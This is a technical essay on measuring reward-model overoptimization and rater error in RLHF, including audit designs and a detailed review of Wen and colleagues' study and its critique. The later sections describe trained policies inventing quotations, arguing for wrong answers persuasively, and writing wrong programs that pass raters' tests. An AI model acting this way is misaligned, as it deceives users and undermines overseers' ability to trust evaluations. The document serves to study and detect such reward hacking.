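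With real language models, the weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison between two answers that had each become 17,000 times more likely would have a weight of about 300 million, which the exponent reduces to 1.02. The policies improved, but the exact density ratios can't explain much of the gain because the resulting weights are nearly equal.

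### Prediction errors and rater errors

A reward model can overrate an output because it mispredicts the raters or because the raters themselves are wrong. Let $\hat r$ be its predicted approval rate for some type of output, $h$ the raters' actual approval rate, and $g$ the share of those outputs that are correct. Then

$$\hat r - g = (\hat r - h) + (h - g)$$

We can call $\hat r - h$ the *prediction error* and $h - g$ the *raters' net error*. For dense answers, the predicted and actual approval rates are both 76%, but only 30% of the answers are correct. The prediction error is therefore zero, and the raters' net error is 46 percentage points. Reweighting the training data would leave the score at 76%, because that prediction was already accurate.

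When gibberish gets a high score, the error comes from the reward model rather than the raters, who would reject the output immediately. A few of their verdicts would be enough to reveal the error. Researchers can therefore look for the source of errors by showing raters some of the policy's highest-scoring outputs. If the raters reject many of them, the reward model has mispredicted their judgments. If they approve outputs that the gold labels mark as wrong, the raters are at fault.

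Corrections for covariate shift are meant to recover $h$, so even a perfect one would reproduce the raters' mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly suggests separate remedies: length-controlled evaluation for raters' preference for long answers, and repeated data collection for distribution shift.

Many experiments on overoptimization, where a policy's true quality falls as its score keeps rising, can reveal only prediction errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As policies optimized the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. The gold score defined true quality in this setup, so the fall was entirely due to prediction errors. Ackermann and colleagues used the same design in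 their main language experiments. Human raters who can be fooled would add another source of error.

### KL divergence from the base policy

The easiest way to track the shift is to measure the KL divergence from the base policy. This requires no labels because it is calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to the policy's outputs. Researchers watch the divergence closely during training, and Lambert mentions that a very large value can indicate a bug.

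KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy, but not in which direction. In the plain-and-dense example, a policy that gave no dense answers and one that gave 26% dense answers would each be about 0.1 nats from the base policy, but the rater error rate would fall to 7% for the first and rise to 19% for the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL divergence.

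Rare outputs can also become vastly more common without adding much to the KL divergence. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are of a kind that the base policy produced one time in a million. The KL divergence is then only 0.08 nats, although $C$ is about 10. Huang and colleagues point out that the chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

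For yes-or-no verdicts, this example involves at most 1% of outputs, but a reward model's scores may have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme scoring errors are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards under a KL penalty while being no better than the base policy. The reward models the paper tested didn't seem to have such errors.

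The reported figure can be misleading in other ways. To keep training stable, developers often clip the log of each output's density ratio at some limit, and Tang and colleagues treat this clipping as a separate source of error. A limit of 5 would reduce the KL divergence reported in the rare-output example from 0.08 nats to 0.04. The training method also matters. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement. If the reward model learned from other models' outputs, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, distance from the base policy may not reflect distance from the reward model's training data.

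### A classifier for old and new outputs

A classifier can compare the policy's outputs directly with the reward model's training data, even if nobody knows the probabilities under the models that wrote the data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of outputs from the training data and the current policy. For this purpose they should answer the same prompts, so that the classifier can't rely on differences in topic.
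2. Label each output by its source, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing.
3. Train the classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test outputs. If the sources are alike, accuracy should be near 50%. With 1,000 test outputs, chance alone would push it above 52.6% only about one time in 20.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which compares sets of driving scenarios, shows that the total variation distance is at least twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, and exactly twice that amount for the best possible classifier. At $\beta = 20$ in the plain-and-dense example, a classifier that guesses "policy" for dense answers and "training data" for plain ones is right 80% of the time, so the distance is about 0.6. A shift of that size can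 raise the rater error rate by at most 60 percentage points. But a weak classifier can miss a large shift, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the error rate is unchanged.

High classifier accuracy doesn't prove that the shift is harmful either. If a policy starts every answer with "Certainly", a classifier can recognize its outputs almost perfectly even if they are as good as before. *Failing Loudly* (2018) treats detecting a shift, finding the examples that best represent it, and deciding whether it is harmful as separate tasks. Developers can start on the last two tasks by reading the outputs that the classifier most confidently attributes to the policy.

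The classifier's predictions also estimate the density ratio. If it gives an output a 90% chance of coming from the policy, the estimated ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that such estimates tend to work when two distributions are close but are often badly wrong when they are far apart. In one simple test, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall at a steady rate.

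Another option is to look for outliers in the reward model's internal representation of each output. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that outputs that exploited the reward model were consistently much further from the base policy's outputs than normal ones. This could catch gibberish, but probably not dense answers, which the base policy already gave a tenth of the time.

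### Drift in known features

The matched-pair experiments described earlier identify features that raters misjudge. Developers can count how often each feature appears in the reward model's data, then count it in the policy's outputs at regular points during training. Unlike KL divergence, comparing these counts shows whether the policy is moving toward outputs that raters often misjudge, such as dense answers.

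Comparing how often features appear in reward-model data and in policy outputs can only track features that someone thought to list. It can also miss a combination that raters find convincing, such as a calm tone with a made-up reference, because a policy may learn the combination while the share of outputs with each feature barely changes. An increase in a feature isn't always bad either. Answers may get longer, for example, because they cover more of the question.

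Keeping a known feature such as length steady doesn't guarantee that training is safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train directly on recorded preferences. The correction changed the win rates that policies reached at a given KL divergence, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

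### Reward-model accuracy on fresh outputs

The most direct test of prediction error is to have raters compare new outputs from the current policy and count how often the reward model predicts their choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference between the reward model's performance on the training distribution and on the policy's outputs. Testing on held-out original comparisons isn't enough because, as Sugiyama and colleagues warn, ordinary cross-validation is heavily biased under covariate shift.

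When a policy's outputs become more alike, raters disagree more often about which is better, so the reward model's measured accuracy on new comparisons may fall even if the model is no worse at judging outputs. The rate at which two raters agree on the same pairs provides a baseline. If they agree on 65% of pairs, a reward model that matches one of them on 63% predicts that rater's choices about as well as the other rater does.

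A good average can also hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) says these errors have a larger effect on training than others, so developers should label extra outputs from the top of the score range and report the reward model's accuracy on them separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking outputs with unusually high rewards but little independent support. For the overall average, Tang and colleagues' bound on sampling error favours one output from each of many prompts over several outputs from fewer prompts, if every output costs the same. All of these figures go out of date as the policy changes.

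If the fresh labels come from the same raters, this test doesn't detect the raters' mistakes. The reward model in the plain-and-dense example would pass the test at every value of $\beta$, because it always predicts the approval rate of each type correctly. Detecting those mistakes requires gold labels on the policy's outputs.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a check for an AI judge that rewards each answer with its estimated probability of being correct. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and an answer key showed which of the 25,600 answers in a run were right. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy showed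 no sign of exploiting it. A policy trained for longer might still find errors in the judge, and the check requires an answer key, which many tasks that need human raters don't have.

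## Estimating rater error on optimized outputs

A developer with an answer key or a panel of experts can count the raters' mistakes and report their accuracy as a single figure. In the plain-and-dense example, accuracy falls from 88.5% on the base policy's answers to 52% at $\beta = 30$.

### What one accuracy figure hides

An accuracy figure is an average over a particular set of outputs, so it can vary with the set even within one project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people agreed on the better of two summaries from about 65% to about 85% of the time. Agreement was lowest when the least proficient labelers made the hardest comparisons, between two outputs sampled with extra randomness from a single trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues had noted a year earlier that pairs of similar outputs from one policy play a large role in training. A figure from easier comparisons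 therefore overstates the quality of much of the training data.

Accuracy also merges false positives with false negatives. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested an AI judge that checks whether chatbots have applied an organization's rules correctly. The judge agreed with human labels on 80.5% of 200 responses. The reported rates imply that it missed errors in 35 of the 115 responses that contained them (30.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 85 (4.7%). If a developer used this judge as a reward, those 35 responses would be false positives, because they would be rewarded as correct. Assuming a 19.5% error rate in both directions would underestimate the false positive rate by about a third.

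A rater's overall accuracy can change even when the rater doesn't. Suppose a rater approves 50% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones. This rater is 90.5% accurate on a policy that is right 90% of the time, but 59% accurate on one that is right 20% of the time. The first figure is high mostly because that policy produces few wrong outputs for the rater to approve.

Average accuracy is still somewhat useful as a rough screen. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than the usual one and improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They recommend reporting false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but almost all the error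 rates in their review came from fixed sets of outputs.

### Agreement in place of accuracy

Many projects have no gold labels, so they report how often raters agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls agreement "quite high". The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, reports that an automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, only 5 points below the 71% agreement between experts. For pass-or-fail criteria, *MKA* (2026) reports 96.2% agreement between its automated rater and people, and 99.8% between people.

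Agreement measures consistency, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't determine the error rate. Suppose two raters judge the same outputs, and each output is either correct or wrong. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them has made a mistake. Whenever they agree on the wrong verdict, both have. Their average error rate is therefore

$$e = \frac{1 - A}{2} + s$$

where $A$ is the rate of agreement and $s$ is the share of outputs that both misjudge. If $A$ is 72.6%, then $e$ is 13.7% plus $s$. Independent errors would make $s$ about 2.7% and the error rate about 16%. If both raters fell for the same convincing mistakes on 30% of outputs, the error rate would be about 44%, with exactly the same agreement. Nothing in the agreement data can tell these cases apart.

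Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. In *MKA*, observed agreement was 96.2% and chance alone would have produced 57.6%, so kappa is $(0.962 - 0.576)/(1 - 0.576)$, or about 0.91. This correction keeps the score from being high merely because most outputs pass, but it still counts shared mistakes as real agreement.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, $k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$, converts a panel of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, which is 2.2 for this panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about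 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8 in both cases, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. When two judges disagreed about an answer, the human annotators disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed. A developer can therefore use disagreement between judges to find difficult outputs, but this will not catch errors that every evaluator misses.

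Human raters may share fewer mistakes than AI judges, which often learn from similar data. But human raters can still rely on the same shortcut, as OpenAI's did in 2019 when they favoured copied summaries. Adding more raters with the same habit would have raised confidence in the result without making it more accurate.

### Natural and induced distributions

Suppose a developer has gold labels and finds that raters are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this may provide no safety in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He considers a setup in which two AIs debate and a person answers the questions that decide the debate. One can assume that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but that fraction must be defined over some distribution of questions.

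A *natural distribution* might contain the questions that people normally receive, while the *induced distribution* contains those they receive once the AI agents have learned to play well. Trained agents could concentrate on strange questions, nearly all from the small fraction that people get wrong. If people answer 1% of natural questions wrongly and the agents make exactly those questions 100 times as common, people will answer every question wrongly, even though their error rate on the natural distribution is still 1%.

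The same holds for a single policy and its raters, where the natural distribution is the base policy's outputs and the induced distribution is the trained policy's outputs.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions people would face have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time can give better answers, which provides some evidence about $\varepsilon$ if the distribution is also known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise $\varepsilon$, which makes the debate more cautious, until the system stops making progress, and then reduce it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing".

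The first reply gives an estimate of how often people are wrong, provided that the team doesn't make the same mistakes as the individuals. The second gives only a setting for the system. Irving considers the natural distribution hard to know, but anyone who can run the trained agents can sample from the induced one. The hard part of measuring rater error is therefore finding correct verdicts on those samples.

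Wei Dai also doubted that a small $\varepsilon$ would help with a particular question, because all the relevant human answers might lie within a tiny fraction of the distribution. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought one number was too simple a description of human error. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make predictable ones. This is a reason to measure error separately for each type of output, as in the matched-pair experiments, as well as overall.

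### An audit of the trained policy

A developer can measure the change in rater error directly by comparing the base policy with the trained one. Wen and colleagues, who found that the false positive rate rose after RLHF, used a design that others can copy:

1. **Sample both policies on the same prompts.** Wen and colleagues drew 250 random questions for each of their tasks and took an answer from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it.
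2. **Hide the source.** Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote an output. Each rater should also see a prompt only once, because people may judge a question better the second time.
3. **Collect ordinary verdicts.** Raters work with the time limit, tools and instructions that they would have in training. An audit with more careful raters would measure someone else's error rate.
4. **Collect gold labels separately.** Whoever decides the correct verdict shouldn't see the raters' verdicts or the source.
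5. **Compare false positive rates on prompts where both outputs are wrong.**
6. **Repeat at several checkpoints,** which are saved copies of the policy from different stages of training.

Comparing the policies only on prompts where both fail prevents a change in which prompts they fail from looking like a change in how convincing their wrong answers are. Suppose a base policy gives wrong answers to 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and raters approve 20% of the wrong answers to easy prompts and 60% of those to hard ones. The false positive rate is 40%. Training then teaches the policy to solve 80 of the easy prompts and changes nothing else. Raters approve 4 of the 20 remaining wrong answers to easy prompts and 60 of the 100 to hard ones, so the rate rises to 53%. The policy's wrong answers haven't become more convincing. On the 120 prompts where both versions fail, the rate is 53% for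 both.

Developers should still report the unrestricted rate, because it is the share of the trained policy's wrong outputs that raters will accept. The restricted comparison tests whether the policy's wrong outputs have become more convincing.

### Tracking error across checkpoints

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar audit on an AI judge. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on those judgments. A program checked the final answers against a key not used in training. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

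Approval can rise because the policy's answers have changed or because the judge has. To separate the two, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score the wrong answers from before and after a round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, though the number of wrong answers barely changed. Three judges from different model families also unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

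Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning step by step, so the size of the effect is not typical. With reasoning allowed, the model started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 8.6 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. If $a$ is accuracy, an identity explains how both can be true:

$$\text{approval rate} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

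Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. When few answers are wrong, even a very high FPR adds little to the gap between approval and accuracy, so a developer who tracks only those two measures can miss the high FPR.

A simple, partial check can reveal a problem. *PROBE* (2026) describes an AI auditor that learns to provoke rule violations in agents that use software tools, with part of its reward coming from an AI judge. During training, the judge's count of one type of violation, changing data without asking for confirmation, rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that looked for the same violation confirmed none of them. On a sample of the judge's verdicts across four rules, human annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another, but the judge agreed with them only about as often as expected by chance.

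Accuracy can fail to improve during training for reasons other than evaluator error. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) checked for this by repeating the training with gold labels as the reward. Under an AI judge, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters had stayed flat, and at one checkpoint the judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. With gold labels, the model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points in 150 steps, so the judge was the obstacle. A model with 0.5 billion parameters showed no clear gain with either reward and may just have needed longer training.

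When people do the rating, each checkpoint adds work. An audit of 250 prompts at the base policy and four checkpoints requires 1,250 ordinary verdicts and 1,250 gold labels. Using the same prompts for all five policies makes their results comparable, but no rater should judge responses to the same prompt from more than one of them, so the developer needs at least five raters or groups of raters.

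### How many labels an audit needs

If a developer samples outputs at random and the true rate is $p$, the 95% margin of error with $n$ labels is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The margin is widest at $p = 50\%$, where a margin of 5 points requires

$$n = 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 385$$

About 385 fresh labels are enough to estimate the rater error rate on a trained policy, regardless of the model's size or how many outputs it produces. Estimating the false positive rate requires 385 *wrong* outputs. To find that many, the developer must label about 575 outputs if 67% are wrong, as in the plain-and-dense example at $\beta = 30$, and 3,850 if only 10% are wrong.

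Comparing two policies takes more labels. If both are wrong on the same 100 prompts and their false positive rates are 40% and 60%, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is almost 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 740 such prompts, or somewhat fewer if raters tend to give both answers to a prompt the same verdict. Adding outputs helps more than adding raters to the same outputs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns against counting ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations, because this makes the result look far more certain than it is.

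It may seem wasteful to collect new labels when a project already has hundreds for the base policy. A developer could instead reweight the old labels, counting each one in proportion to its output's density ratio $w$. Suppose there are 500 labels from the base policy in the plain-and-dense example, and the trained policy gives only dense answers. About 50 of the labeled answers are dense, and each has a weight of 10. The other 450 have a weight of zero. The *effective sample size* is the number of fresh labels that would give about the same precision:

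$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(50 \times 10)^2}{50 \times 10^2} = 50$$

This equals 500 divided by the average density ratio over the trained policy's own outputs, which is 10 here.

| | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = 30$ | Only dense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense answers | 33% | 69% | 91% | 100% |
| Effective sample from 500 old labels | 312 | 103 | 60 | 50 |
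| Largest margin of error (points) | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Reweighting is worthwhile here after light training, but after heavy training the 500 old labels are no more informative than 50 or 60 new ones. Larger shifts make it impractical. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) relates the required sample size to the chi-squared divergence, and *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in fairly general conditions, reweighting needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a reliable estimate needs about 22,000 labels.

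A developer could avoid such extreme ratios by reweighting broad types of answers, such as plain and dense, instead of individual outputs. This assumes that raters err as often on the trained policy's dense answers as on the base policy's, but training may have changed that error rate.

Reweighting fails completely if the old sample contains no outputs of the kind that the policy now favours. If only one base answer in 1,000 were dense, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none, and reweighting could not estimate how raters judge them. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trained policy still gave some plain answers, the 500 plain answers in the sample would all have the same weight, so the effective sample size would be 500. The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be close to 1 and falls far below 1 when the sample lacks outputs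 that the policy often produces.

### Gold labels where experts also struggle

Every step of the audit depends on the gold labels, which become less certain on hard tasks. Errors in these labels can raise the measured false positive rate above the raters' true rate. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and raters approve 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If 40 of the correct outputs are mislabeled as wrong, 240 outputs are labeled wrong in total. Raters approve 60 of the 200 that really are wrong and 38 of the 40 that aren't, so the measured rate is 41% instead of 30%. This distortion gets worse as the policy improves, because real errors make up a smaller share of the outputs labeled wrong.

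Expert teams can remove some of these mistakes. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be near the limit of expert knowledge. Outside specialists reviewed each problem and answer, AI models tried each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and the internal experts settled on a final version. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 marked as uncertain. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original problem or answer was wrong.

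An audit should include an "uncertain" category for outputs that even experts can't settle. The developer can reasonably leave these out of the error rates but should report how many there are, since raters probably do worst on them. Experts can also agree on a wrong judgment, and the audit will then count raters who make the same mistake as correct.

**Planted errors** avoid this difficulty because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five groups of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong. For each of 191 science questions from GPQA, it has one correct solution and one flawed solution that experts checked or wrote, aiming for mistakes that would deceive a non-expert. For mathematics, a model inserted an error into each of 95 correct solutions, and people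 checked the results.

The notes let auditors check whether a rater found the actual error. Programmers who judged arguments about code scored 0.89 out of 1 at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, but they identified the flaw in only 60% of the flawed arguments. Some of the difference may come from two people describing the same flaw differently. Still, a rater who rejects a wrong output for a bad reason may approve the next wrong output, so auditors should ask raters for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

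Planted errors can also help estimate how many of a policy's own errors raters miss. Suppose a developer plants 50 errors in a policy's outputs and raters catch 30 of them, or 60%. If they also catch 90 of the policy's own errors, and these are equally easy to spot, the policy made about 150 errors and the raters missed about 60. But training against raters favours errors that raters overlook, so they probably missed more than that. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws may differ from those of deceptive or trained models. Inserting errors into the trained policy's own correct outputs would preserve its style, but not the kinds of errors it makes.

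Their medical questions differ in that all the errors are a model's own, but the answer key is less certain. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer, which could mean that the question was hard or that the key was wrong.

**Delayed outcomes** can settle questions that no expert can judge at the time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after an AI model's training cutoff. The model proposes a conclusion, raters assess it without knowing how the project turned out, and the published result serves as the gold label. They also suggest tasks that are hard for the raters but easy for a specialist in the field. Both methods measure rater error on questions that somebody can answer. Applying that error rate to questions that nobody can answer yet assumes that it carries over, which the audit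 can't check.

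## Human studies of rater error before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured rater error before and after training their models, and raters made more mistakes after training in all three comparisons. A second team later found serious faults in how the study trained its models, but not in how it measured rater error.

### Tasks, rewards and raters

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark with four options per question. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

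The base policies were two models with 7 billion parameters, one fine-tuned to imitate people's answers and arguments and the other to imitate reference programs. They were then trained with PPO against three rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from earlier human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and another learned from 38,716 choices by visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena.

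Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they first watched how people checked programs. Most ran a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49, so the raters' verdicts depended more on whether a program passed easy tests than on whether it was right.

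Wen and colleagues started with 45 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 20 students who knew Python. They kept 35 readers and 10 students after dropping those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who simply agreed with the model. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each rater chose one of five levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%, and only levels above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

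### More approval and more mistakes

The table gives the results before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Rater error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, where both versions were wrong | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

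Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. False positives explain only some of these errors. If half of the trained policy's answers were correct and raters approved 65.1% of the wrong ones, false positives would account for about 33 of the 58.5 points. The other 26 points would be correct answers that raters rejected, or about half of all the correct answers. Some of those rejections may have come from raters who weren't sure.

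The matched false positive rates are especially informative for the reading questions. Each question had only two options, so when both versions of the policy were wrong, they had picked the same wrong option. Raters saw a different argument for it from each version and accepted the trained policy's argument about 24 percentage points more often. Wrong programs can differ more, since one may fail a single test and another nearly all of them.

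These rates come from fewer than the 250 questions in each comparison. Wen and colleagues first drew 200 questions on which the two versions were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. They then added 50 on which only one was right, and reweighted the results to reflect how often each case occurred. Only about 100 questions therefore had two wrong answers, which gives each increase in the false positive rate a margin of error of roughly 13 points. All three increases are larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Even for the same base policy, the false positive rate differed by almost 6 points between the two reading comparisons.

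Training also changed how confident the raters were when they were wrong. Readers were fully confident in more wrong answers. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard and that they might have missed a bug.

### How the outputs changed

Both versions of the reading policy made up evidence, but the base policy's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained policy made up more convincing evidence. It defended one wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked them against the text.

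The trained policy also argued more consistently. The base policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject its answer. After training, the policy usually defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to notice.

On programming tasks, the base policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, the policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, which the policy had never seen. The reward favored something close to this, because a wrong program that passed the two easiest tests received the same reward as a correct one.

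The trained policy also wrote wrong programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair, the base program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained program only 26.8%. The raters found the base program's mistake because it was in a short, separate function. They couldn't follow the trained program, relied on their own tests, and approved it. The trained policy also made fewer of the obvious slips that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those slips is good programming, but it also removed clues that had helped raters find other mistakes.

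Wen and colleagues measured the changes in program structure across many programs. The other patterns come from raters' comments and selected examples, so we don't know how much each contributed to the higher false positive rates.

### Effort checks and a control

There is little evidence that the raters made more mistakes because they had become tired or careless. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, which rules out hurried reading, but because of the time limit we can't tell whether they would have spent longer on the trained policy's answers.

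The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result either. It rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. A paired test on the individual raters gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading comparison and 0.049 for programming, where the evidence is weaker because there were few raters.

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning alone didn't make wrong outputs as convincing as they became under the flawed rewards.

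The control doesn't isolate the flaws perfectly. In the reading task, its reward depended only on the chosen option, so training didn't push the policy to improve its arguments. Raters often found them unconvincing and answered "not sure". Rewarding both good arguments and correct answers might have produced more persuasive mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. On the RLHF-trained policy, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the deliberately trained model had an internal signal of its trigger, whereas a policy that makes a convincing mistake may have no internal signal of the error.

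### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, they reproduced the main training pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the base policy answered B 88.5% of the time.

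This happened because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, about 86–88% did not. So for most questions, the policy could only guess and write a good argument for its guess.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check a quotation or compare an answer with the text, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The human raters in the final study had the passage, but many of them still accepted those arguments.

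Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its training as standard practice. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, which don't include the passage, but a reader could easily miss this.

They then retrained a policy with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. Llama 2 can't process such long texts, so they used Llama 3.1 as the policy model. They also had the policy reason before answering, and their new prompts described a check that marked each quotation as genuine or unverified. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

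Since several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the same text missing as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which they take to mean that the policy had stopped exploiting the reward model. The test is too narrow to establish this, because a policy whose accuracy stayed flat while its wrong answers became more convincing would also pass. Flat accuracy with rising approval is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

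Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any part of the human study, so nobody knows how raters would judge the retrained policy's mistakes. If those mistakes were as convincing as in the original experiment, raters would approve 70.2% of them. Since 28% of the retrained policy's answers are wrong, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but approved. The figure for the original base policy was about 22%, because about 48% of its answers were wrong and raters approved 46.7% of those. Users would therefore be slightly better off overall, although each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

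Chandna and colleagues also retrained only one of the three setups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it never received the passage either. In the programming setup, the code truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They consider this less extreme than the reading problem and didn't test its effect. Most of the programming problems were complete, so that comparison is the least affected of the three.

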